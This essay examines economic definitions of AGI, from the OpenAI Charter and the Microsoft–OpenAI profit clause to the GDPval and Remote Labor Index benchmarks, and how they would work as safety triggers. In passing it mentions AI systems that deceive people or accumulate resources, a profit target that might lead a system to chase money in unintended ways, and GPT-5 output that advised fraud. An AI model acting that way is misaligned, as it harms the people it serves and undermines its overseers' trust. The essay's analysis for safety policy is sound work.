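# Economic definitions of AGI as safety triggers, and how far economic impact lags behind capability

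## What economic definitions of AGI say, and what a safety trigger must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do a broad range of tasks about as well as people, or better. Researchers and companies agree on little beyond that. Some define AGI by mental abilities such as reasoning and learning. Others use economic definitions, under which a system counts as AGI once it outperforms people at most paid work, earns a stated profit or raises the economy's growth rate. The best known economic definition comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

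In *Position*, which sets out a scale called "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) note that some people treat AGI as the point at which extreme risks appear, such as systems that deceive people, accumulate resources or improve themselves. If that is right, the arrival of AGI is a natural moment for a developer or a government to tighten safeguards, and somebody has to be able to tell when it has arrived. An economic definition looks promising because economic activity is already measured, but the measurements may come too late to trigger safeguards when they are needed.

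The term "AGI" gives little guidance on its own. OpenAI claimed that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the release of its model Astra on September 3, 2026. In a *Scientific American* article that month, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser points out that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

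### The wording of the OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition contains four conditions, and each leaves a choice open.

"Highly autonomous" means that the system does the work largely by itself. A program that doubles a lawyer's output while the lawyer directs and checks every step would not qualify, however much money it made. OpenAI gives no scale for autonomy, so it is unclear how much supervision a system could need and still qualify. Paraphrases sometimes omit the autonomy condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition close to the Charter's. It is a report for the research organisation RAND, drafted largely by language models under the researchers' direction.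 Its definition is easier to meet than the Charter's because it leaves out autonomy and accepts performance equal to a human's.

Whether a system "outperforms humans" depends on which humans it is compared with and what is measured. Morris and colleagues compare AI systems with adults who have the relevant skill. Their "Competent" level begins at the 50th percentile of those adults and their "Expert" level at the 90th. They match OpenAI's threshold to the level above Expert, though the Charter's wording doesn't rule out a comparison with the average worker. The result may also depend on whether speed and cost count. Musser reports that Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, has used Astra and finds that it does nothing he could not do himself, but does it faster. By that account, Astra does not outperform him on quality but may do so on output per hour.

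"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages, and the answers can differ widely. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 70 do manual work for $30,000 a year and 30 do office work for $100,000. An AI system that outperforms every office worker and no manual worker outperforms humans in 30% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 59% of the wages. If manual work doesn't count, the figure is 100%. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI does not mean to include physical work, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021, but that is weak evidence of what a text written three years earlier meant.

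The last condition, "economically valuable work", depends on what people pay for. Morris and colleagues object that some tasks that require intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value, although part of that value may show up indirectly in sales of books and films. The total value of work is also divided differently over time. Once machines do a job cheaply, people stop paying much for it, and its share of all valuable work shrinks. A system could therefore keep taking over jobs and still never master most of what people then pay for. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey of public opinion on AI, avoids this problem by requiring machines to do almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than today's median human. This fixes the year and the comparison group, but "almost all" still requires a way to count tasks.

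The Charter also names nobody to decide whether a system meets the conditions, and no test for that person to use.

### Work, workers, earnings and growth

Economic definitions fall into four kinds. The definition in OpenAI's Charter concerns ability at valuable work, an idea older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test", which a program passes if it can perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. He meant it to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it take it for a human. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces a passage in which Nilsson suggests measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner as well as financial examiner and computer programmer, so he did not confine the test to desk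 work.

In a passage quoted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2022), Nilsson expressed the belief that human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most paid tasks. The converse does not follow, because a collection of specialised machines might do most paid tasks without what a psychologist would recognise as general intelligence. Counting such a collection as AGI is a defect in a definition of intelligence but may not be one in a safety trigger, since the collection could also be dangerous.

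Other definitions concern the replacement of workers. The usual example comes from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning when every occupation would be fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable, by the survey's definition, when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts instructed respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the condition could be met while everyone still had a job. Sarma and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. A definition that measured replacement would count work that machines had already taken over, for instance the share of paid hours that firms no longer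 buy from people.

The survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is phrased. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 edition, the median date for an even chance of full automation of occupations was 2116, against 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two conditions are nearly the same, yet the medians are 69 years apart. This gap would be a concern for anyone basing a trigger on expert judgement of either condition.

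Profit is another measure of AGI. *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation organisation METR, mentions a threshold of $100 billion in profits, which Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Modern Turing Test" of whether an AI system can turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. Morris and colleagues like the focus on a complex real-world task, but warn that a target of profit alone could introduce alignment risks, meaning that the system might pursue the money in ways its makers never wanted.

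Economy-wide growth is the broadest measure. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term differs from AGI because a system could in principle be transformative without matching people at everything. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of transformative AI and finds them all somewhat ambiguous, because it is hard to say what would count as a radical change in welfare, wealth or power. A numerical threshold is less ambiguous. METR lists growth of 10% a year in world output as a definition of AGI and traces it to remarks by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in February 2025. At that rate output doubles in a little over seven years. Forecasters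 of transformative AI often use a tenfold acceleration in growth instead, according to Sarma and colleagues. The world economy grows at around 3% a year, so that would mean about 30%.

### Ability and realised impact

A more important distinction, which cuts across these four kinds, is between definitions that test ability and definitions that measure realised impact. Ability tests concern what a system could do or earn, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Realised impact is what has already happened in the economy. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson required programs to be able to perform human jobs, but said it did not matter whether anyone had automated those jobs, as long as people could. Part of his reason was that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

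The AI Impacts question also tests ability, while Nadella's benchmark measures realised impact. A profit test can do either, depending on whether the system must already have earned the profit. The Charter is ambiguous because "outperform" could refer to results in an examination or at work. Morris and colleagues read it as implying that the system must be deployed (released into actual use), whereas Sarma and colleagues read it as being about task performance. A company bound by the Charter's definition could choose the reading that suited it.

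Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should be defined by ability. One of their six principles for defining it is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". If a system can demonstrably do the required tasks at the required level, they reason, it is AGI whether or not it has been deployed. If the definition required a certain level of labour substitution, a system's status would depend on laws, social acceptance and ethical or safety concerns. The same system could then count as AGI in a country that had licensed it but not in one that hadn't.

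This seems right as an account of what AGI is. But it creates a problem for anyone who prefers realised impact as an alarm, because a developer may withhold a system that is dangerous, and withholding it keeps the economic figures low.

The case for ability is weaker when it comes to evidence. Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can classify systems unambiguously on their scale without a standardised benchmark of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, still lists a lack of empirical grounding as a critical gap. Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled evaluation can definitively establish the broad, real-world capabilities that cause most concern. A firm that has paid for a system's work for a year knows something about the system that a test may miss.

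Even realised impact is hard to date. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation for which Karnofsky wrote, observes that the transformative effect of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. AI could likewise "lock in" a transformation well before it shows up in the statistics. The moment of lock-in is the one that matters for safety, but official statistics don't record it.

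### What a trigger has to do

A safety trigger is a stated condition that, once met, obliges someone to act, for example by adding safeguards or pausing development. The Charter contains one. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. The Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. This trigger has the advantage of applying before AGI exists, but it depends on a forecast of an event that the Charter defines loosely. The Charter does not specify who must make that forecast, and OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

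A trigger that people can rely on has to meet five requirements:

1. It fires early enough. The people responsible need time to respond before the danger arrives, and some safeguards take months to build.
2. It misses few dangers. Sarma and colleagues warn that systems well short of general intelligence could pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion, which a threshold for AGI might never register.
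3. It raises few false alarms. Pausing is expensive, and people learn to ignore an alarm that keeps going off for nothing. A growth benchmark could fire on a rebound from a recession.
4. Outsiders can check it. Otherwise the developer, who bears the cost of acting, is the only judge of whether to act.
5. Interested parties cannot easily move it. A company can train a model towards a benchmark, and it can also change its prices or the way it reports revenue.

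Some of these requirements conflict. For example, a trigger that gives earlier warning tends to give more false alarms. For a house beside a river, a gauge that measures rain in the hills is a leading indicator. It changes before a flood, so the owner has time to carry the furniture upstairs, but some heavy rains cause no flood. Water in the cellar is a lagging indicator. It is almost never wrong and helps the owner decide on repairs, but it comes too late to save the furniture.

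Realised economic impact necessarily lags capability, because someone has to adopt a system before it can change output or employment. Suppose a system gains an ability at time *C*, an economic measure crosses its threshold after a lag *L*, and the danger from that ability arrives at time *D*. The trigger fires at *C* + *L*, so its lead time is *D* − *C* − *L*. If the ability is dangerous as soon as it exists, *D* equals *C*, and the trigger fires *L* after the danger arrives. If safeguards take time *R* to put in place, the trigger is early enough only when the lead time is at least *R*. A regulator can shorten *L* by setting the threshold low enough for the modest effects of earlier, weaker systems to cross it, but then more of the alarms will be false.

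Economic triggers are appealing despite this handicap because money and jobs are concrete. Accountants and statistical offices already count them, under rules that weren't written with AI in mind, and a dispute about last year's payroll is easier to settle than one about whether a machine is intelligent. Despite their objections to the Charter, Morris and colleagues credit it with offering a potential yardstick in economic value. Once a system is on the market, people also try it on a far wider range of tasks than any team of examiners could devise. Leading benchmarks, by contrast, often saturate within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note, meaning that the top systems score so well that the test no longer separates them.

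Nearly all of these advantages come from measuring realised impact. An auditor can confirm that a firm earned a profit, but not that a system could have earned one, and a claim that machines could do most paid work needs the contested evaluation that an economic definition seemed to avoid. The Charter's wording sounds as solid as economic statistics but doesn't require anyone to consult them. Sarma and colleagues argue that developments in capability should inform safety and security measures, since dangerous abilities can matter before wide deployment, while policy on labour and education can wait for observed changes in the economy. By that reasoning, an economic trigger would be a sound basis for retraining programmes but a poor one for safeguards, unless economic impact follows capability quickly or the danger follows it slowly.

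## How to test whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work

To turn the Charter's phrase into a measurement, an evaluator must list the work, weight each item, choose the people to compare with, and decide what counts as doing better and how much help the system may have. Each of these choices can change the result for the same system. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks from autumn 2025, differ on most of them. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

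### The list of work and its weights

The usual list of occupations and their tasks for the United States is O*NET, a Department of Labor database. One of its tasks is "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests." Before an examiner can test a system on this, somebody has to turn it into a specific assignment with specific files, and the score will depend on how hard a case they choose.

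Freelance projects avoid this problem because a client has already written the brief and paid for the result. Scale AI, a company that supplies and evaluates training data, chose freelance work for the Remote Labor Index because such work shows most clearly what AI agents can do on their own. But firms mostly give freelancers work that is easy to separate from the rest of their business, so a list of freelance projects leaves out much of what employees do.

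The simplest weighting counts every task equally, which gives an accountant's filing as much weight as her audits. Weighting by hours would be fairer, but O*NET rates tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, not hours. Wages are easy to add up for whole occupations because the government publishes employment and pay for each. But employers pay for jobs, not tasks, so dividing a nurse's salary between writing notes and changing dressings requires a further assumption.

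### Whether physical work counts

The result may depend more on whether the test counts physical work than on any other choice. In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of US wages. They classified occupations using O*NET survey answers about things like working outdoors or operating vehicles.

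An AI system that outperforms people in all of those jobs and no others would still fall short of "most", whether the test counts jobs or wages. To pass on wages, it would also have to outperform people in about 7% of the remaining work, measured by pay. If the test leaves out physical work, the same system scores 100%. A much weaker system could also pass this narrower test, since it would only need to outperform people in just over half of remote work by pay, or about 23% of all wages.

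These figures are rough because they use whether people can do a job from home as a proxy for whether software could do it. Counting by task rather than by job might also give a higher share, since people in physical jobs do paperwork too. The wage share is so close to half that small changes in method could change whether a system meets the threshold. Anyone who writes "most" into a trigger should therefore say beforehand whether physical work counts.

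### GDPval

*GDPval* is OpenAI's test of how well models do paid work on a computer. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and from each they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total of its O*NET tasks, using the language model GPT-4o to label each task as digital or not. The 44 occupations they selected together earn about $3 trillion a year. US wages total more than $10 trillion, so even a perfect score would leave most paid work, measured by wages, untested.

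Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own past work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published scores come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation. These take a professional nearly seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices.

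Other experts in the same occupation grade the results by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. The graders may still have been able to guess which was which. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for example, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

GDPval uses wages to choose occupations but not to calculate the score. It includes five tasks from each occupation, so all occupations count equally, however many people work in them. Weighting the score by the tasks' dollar value would probably lower it, because models won less often on longer tasks, which cost more.

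In the first results, graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the top score had risen to 74% by February 2026, for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

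OpenAI says AGI may have arrived with its model Astra. The benchmark tables in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), cover professional work but don't include a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of valuable work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ran GDPval tasks on Astra and found that it took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its version of the test ranks models against each other without including human work, so it can't show whether Astra outperforms people.

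### What counts as outperforming

GDPval's headline figure counts ties as well as wins, so it overstates how often a model outperforms professionals. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting scored 71% but won only 50% of comparisons, so if only wins count, it did not outperform professionals in most of them.

An average win rate can also hide how the wins are spread. A model that won 90% of comparisons in two fifths of occupations and 40% in the rest would have an overall win rate of 60%, yet it would outperform people in only a minority of occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues found large differences of this kind. The strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale work, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate.

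The result also depends on which people the system is compared with. GDPval's professionals are probably better than the median worker in their occupations, so a model could outperform the typical worker well before it reached 50% against them. The comparator can also change over time, because workers now use AI themselves, and a professional who uses the same model is harder to beat. A test meant to last several years needs a fixed comparator, such as the unaided professional of 2025.

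A win rate also gives little information about reliability. OpenAI had new experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. They most often called it acceptable but weaker, and rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost roughly 61% of its comparisons, so the catastrophic cases come to nearly 2 in every 100 pieces of its work. It is hard to say whether people make such mistakes less often, because the experts did not rate the human work in the same way. An employer might still prefer a slower worker who never makes catastrophic mistakes.

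On cost, models look far ahead until somebody has to check their work. GPT-5 produced its answers about 90 times faster than the professionals and at about 1/474 of the cost. But an expert took 109 minutes on average to review an answer, against 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. If the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

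*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the time that the expert needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, this works out only 1.12 times faster than having the expert do everything. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been better off without it.

The formula also helps test whether a system is "highly autonomous", as the Charter requires. Even if a model's work were always good enough, an expert who spent 109 minutes checking each piece would still need 27% of the time it takes to do the tasks alone, and so could work at most 3.7 times faster. A test could limit this percentage, but the limit shouldn't be zero, because managers also check the work of human employees.

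### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often an AI agent can complete a whole freelance project. Scale AI developed it with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere, for a total of 240 projects worth $143,991. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean time was 28.9 hours. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

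Three evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with what the freelancer delivered, and the majority decides whether the agent succeeded. The agent succeeds if its work fulfils the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work". The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the agent succeeds.

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The agents often failed in basic ways. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports that 45.6% of failed projects had poor-quality work and 35.7% were incomplete, with faults such as truncated videos or missing files.

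The newest scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Fable 5's score amounts to about 38 of the 240 projects, so sampling error alone could shift it by about five percentage points either way.

Some of the improvement since October probably comes from better testing conditions. The first agents had an hour per project and a budget of at most $30. The agents tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. Their budget was usually $50, but Fable 5 had $150. More time and money are realistic if a client would pay for them, but they make the old and new scores hard to compare. A trigger based on RLI would need to state how much the tester may spend.

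The July results also show why AI systems can't yet do the checking. An automated judge calibrated on earlier models gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to notice this, and current AI agents are weak at operating that kind of software.

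### Why the two benchmarks give such different pictures

The difference between 84.9% and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 is too large to come from sampling error. The most likely cause is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, delivered as text or office files. RLI favours design, video, audio and 3D modelling, partly because evaluators must be able to inspect the result in a web browser. The early agents' successes on RLI support this explanation. They included report writing and data retrieval, the sort of work that dominates GDPval, along with some audio and image generation.

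The length of the projects seems a less convincing explanation for the low scores, although Brand and Burnham give it as one reason. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some that would take a person hours.

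Different standards of success probably contribute as well. GDPval graders choose the better of two pieces of work, so a polished document may win even if a client would have sent it back. RLI evaluators judge whether a client would accept the work. Limited software could also have lowered some RLI scores. Some of the agents worked on Linux computers, which don't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable substitutes that would have hindered a freelancer too.

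Nobody has run an experiment to separate these causes, such as applying the RLI standard to GDPval's tasks. Until somebody does, neither score is a good estimate of the share of valuable work that AI can do. GDPval covers office work that somebody has already specified carefully, and RLI covers a multimedia-heavy part of the freelance market.

Both benchmarks leave out much of what people do in a job. They are one-shot tests in which the model receives a single set of instructions, works alone and delivers a result. For example, an account manager preparing a quote in GDPval has the request and the price list. At work, she might first have to find out what the client really needs, remember that the client paid late last year and ask a colleague whether the factory can deliver in time. She might then have to negotiate and answer for any mistake.

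GDPval and RLI both exclude work of this kind because it is hard to standardise. GDPval has no tasks that require proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge (what experienced workers know but have not written down) or communication with other people. RLI has no tutoring, customer service or projects whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems do worse when they have to find the context for a task themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote the GDPval instructions to be less than half as long, leaving out details such as where to find the data and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and law, puts the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones. Its tasks take people only about two hours, but the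 top score in February 2026 was 30%. This is weaker evidence, because the task writers deliberately made the tasks hard for AI.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions. They expect people to spend more of their time delegating and checking work, as programmers already do. This seems right, and it makes a high score only limited evidence that a system meets the Charter's definition. If a system does every separable task better than people but relies on them to decide what the tasks are, it does not yet outperform them at whole jobs.

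### When success changes the weights

Weighting work by wages or prices creates a further problem, because AI can change both. Suppose an economy has three kinds of work, worth 60, 25 and 15. An AI system comes to outperform people at the first kind, which is 60% of the total value, so it passes the test. Competition then cuts the price of that work by 80%, while people buy the same amount of it. The work is now worth 12 in an economy of 52, or 23% of the total, so the system fails the test although it is as capable as before.

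If AI goes on to master the work worth 25, the test succeeds again:

| Stage | Value of work at which AI is better | Value of other work | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI masters the work worth 60 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Price of that work falls by 80% | 12 | 40 | 23% |
| AI masters the work worth 25 | 37 | 15 | 71% |
| Price of that work falls by 80% | 17 | 15 | 53% |

The size of the effect depends on demand. Cheaper work attracts more customers, and if people bought more than 3.3 times as much after the price cut, its value would stay above 40 and the test would still succeed. That is plausible for some services, but most people need only one tax return prepared a year at any price. This shift of value towards work that machines can't do is also one reason automation may raise growth less than people expect.

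Making the trigger permanent, so that it stays on once the test has succeeded, solves the problem in the example above but fails if AI improves in smaller steps. If the work worth 60 has two parts, worth 40 and 20, and AI masters the larger part first, its share is 40%. The price of that part then falls by 80%, so it is worth 8 in an economy of 68. When AI masters the smaller part, its share is 28 out of 68, or 41%. The test has never succeeded, though AI now outperforms people at the same work as in that example. This failure is a practical concern because AI progress so far has been closer to gradual improvement than to a sudden jump.

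Fixed weights solve the problem. The tester lists the work people did in a base year and what they earned for it, then uses those figures in every later test. AI's share would then reach 60% in both examples, and falling prices would not reduce it. In the first example, the share would rise to 85% once AI mastered the work worth 25. Statistical offices use a similar method when they track the price of a fixed basket of goods over several years.

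Mazeika and colleagues already do this on a small scale. Their "dollars earned" measure values each project at what the human freelancer charged, however cheaply an AI agent could do it. They also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing the whole fixed set of projects:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method for each project) / (total cost using people)

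Suppose two projects cost $100 and $900 when people do them, and an AI agent can complete only the cheaper one, for $10. Its automation rate is 50%, but it earns only $100 of a possible $1,000, or 10%. Autoflation is 9%, because the total cost falls from $1,000 to $910. The agent can therefore do half the work if projects are weighted equally, or a tenth if they are weighted by price.

With fixed weights, however, the list goes out of date. A list from 1900 would give a lot of weight to ploughing, harvesting and washing clothes by hand, so ordinary machines would have scored well on it long before computers could hold a conversation. A list from 2025 would eventually have the same problem, and it would also omit new work that people had moved into. Some of that work, such as supervising AI systems, might be especially relevant to safety.

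Updating the list every few years would add the new work but also bring back the falling weights. An outdated list seems the smaller problem for a safety trigger, because its errors grow slowly and anyone can see them, whereas changing weights can stop the trigger from firing even as capability increases. A regulator could keep the old list for the trigger and publish a current one beside it.

### Earlier warning and less realism

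The main advantage of an ability test is that a developer can run it before releasing a model, when adoption and revenue are still zero. Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval partly because they regard adoption rates and GDP growth as lagging indicators. Some delay remains because good grading is slow. Their method uses nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison takes more than an hour, so a full evaluation needs about 2,000 hours of expert work per model. Even with enough graders, that could take weeks, but a new technology can take years to spread through an economy.

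This advantage depends on someone being required to run the test on each new model and publish the result. A developer that chooses its own benchmarks can drop one, and OpenAI's launch post for Astra shows how easily a gap in the results can appear. Publishing the tasks also makes it easier to train a model for the test. OpenAI has published the 220 GDPval tasks behind its scores, while 230 of RLI's 240 projects are private.

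The loss of realism makes it hard to choose a threshold. A government trigger set at 50% on GDPval would have fired by February 2026 at the latest, while one set at 50% on RLI would not have fired on any score published by July 2026. Both tests concern economically valuable work, but neither threshold corresponds to a known level of danger.

For safeguards against misuse, a cleaner but less realistic test such as GDPval may give a more useful warning than a more realistic one, though with more false alarms. A high GDPval score doesn't show that firms could do without their staff. But a person who wants to misuse a model can write the instructions, supply the context, check the results and try again after a failure, so a model that is too unreliable to replace an employee may still be good enough for misuse.

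## The profit test in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

For nearly seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract that tied money to whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft had paid for access to OpenAI's technology, and it stood to lose some of its rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The two companies therefore needed a yes-or-no answer that both would accept, which benchmarks like GDPval don't provide. They tried the Charter's definition, then a profit test, then a panel of experts. In April 2026 they stopped making payments depend on AGI.

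### The 2019 contract

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. The trial exhibits, released in May 2026, included Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a report from The Verge, the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

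This is the Charter's definition, except that it says "a system" where the Charter says "systems". A collection of specialised programs that together did most paid work might therefore meet the Charter's definition but not the contract's. Probably nobody intended the difference, but lawyers could have argued about it with billions of dollars at stake. The contract's definition also has the Charter's other ambiguities.

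OpenAI wanted the clause because it needed Microsoft's money but did not want to sign away AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), Willison quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement, which offered Microsoft a licence to "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied computing infrastructure. According to the Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI insisted on the AGI condition.

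Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that some Microsoft executives never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable". They accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI. They may also have thought AGI was too remote for the concession to matter. The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT* quotes internal emails from 2017 in which the Microsoft executive Harry Shum wrote that he had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI".

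### The $100 billion test

In 2023 the companies reportedly added a test for what they called "sufficient AGI". The details come from press accounts of unpublished documents, chiefly a report by the technology news site The Information on papers that OpenAI had distributed to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

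The $100 billion was total profit over time, though people often mistake it for annual profit. A company that earned $10 billion a year would reach it in ten years.

The test also concerned the ability to earn the money, so OpenAI did not need to have earned any. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* instead says the systems must generate the returns. It adds that the threshold could be many years away, because OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029. This conclusion holds only if the profit has to appear in OpenAI's accounts. Under the wording in The Information, a company still making losses could pass, and Landymore reads the test the same way.

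The size of the threshold came from OpenAI's financing. OpenAI's for-profit arm capped what each investor could earn, and anything above the cap was to go to the non-profit. Landymore gives the figure as about $92 billion, not $100 billion. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, disclosed at the trial, included a target return of $92 billion. So $92 billion may have been Microsoft's share of the total owed to all the early investors, though none of these accounts confirms it.

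Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, so $92 billion is roughly seven times its investment. If it had invested half as much on the same terms, its part of the threshold would have been half as high for the same technology. The test makes more sense as a bargain between investors than as a definition of AGI, because it let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it in full. Plenty of technology could pass a test like this without being AGI, since Microsoft has earned far more than $100 billion from ordinary software.

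The ability to earn a total of $100 billion also means little without a time limit, and the press accounts don't mention one. A system that can stay on the market for 20 years needs to earn an average of $5 billion a year, while one that rivals overtake after two years needs $50 billion a year. Deciding whether a system passes requires forecasting its prices, customers and competitors, and agreeing on which costs to deduct.

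The two companies could easily have disagreed about such a forecast, and an auditor couldn't have settled the argument. Mint reports that OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion at the end of March 2026. Investors who pay that price presumably expect the company to earn much more than $100 billion in total, so OpenAI could have offered the valuation as evidence that it had passed the test. Microsoft could have replied that the investors were paying for systems OpenAI had not built yet.

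It is also unclear how the profit test related to the 2019 definition. The Decoder describes the test as an addition to the Charter's wording. OpenAI would then have had to satisfy both, so the 2023 change would have made AGI harder to declare. Landymore treats "sufficient AGI" as something OpenAI could declare separately, in which case the change would have given OpenAI another way to declare AGI.

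### Who decided, and what each side stood to gain

The companies changed the judge as well as the test:

| Period | Test | Who decided | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | The Charter's definition | OpenAI's board | Rights to AGI technology |
| From 2023 (as reported) | Ability to earn about $100 billion in total | OpenAI, subject to Microsoft's approval | Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology |
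| From October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI declared, and an expert panel verified | Its share of OpenAI's revenue and some exclusive rights |
| From April 27, 2026 | None for revenue share | Nobody | No revenue share |

Under the 2019 arrangement, OpenAI decided whether AGI had arrived and stood to gain if it had. This conflict of interest was reduced by the fact that OpenAI's board belonged to a non-profit with a duty to its mission. But a finding of AGI would still have freed OpenAI from two obligations it disliked, which were to sell its models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to pay Microsoft part of its revenue.

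If OpenAI took in $40 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, a finding of AGI one year earlier would save OpenAI $8 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. Microsoft therefore had a reason to deny that any system qualified, and it could delay a finding of "sufficient AGI" by withholding its approval.

OpenAI also had reasons to wait. It depended on Microsoft for the hardware to train and run its models, and a disputed declaration could have led to a long lawsuit in which a court had to interpret "most economically valuable work". By 2025 it also needed Microsoft's consent to convert into a for-profit company, and Landymore reports that it risked losing $20 billion in funding if it did not convert. Microsoft refused to agree unless it kept access to OpenAI's technology after AGI.

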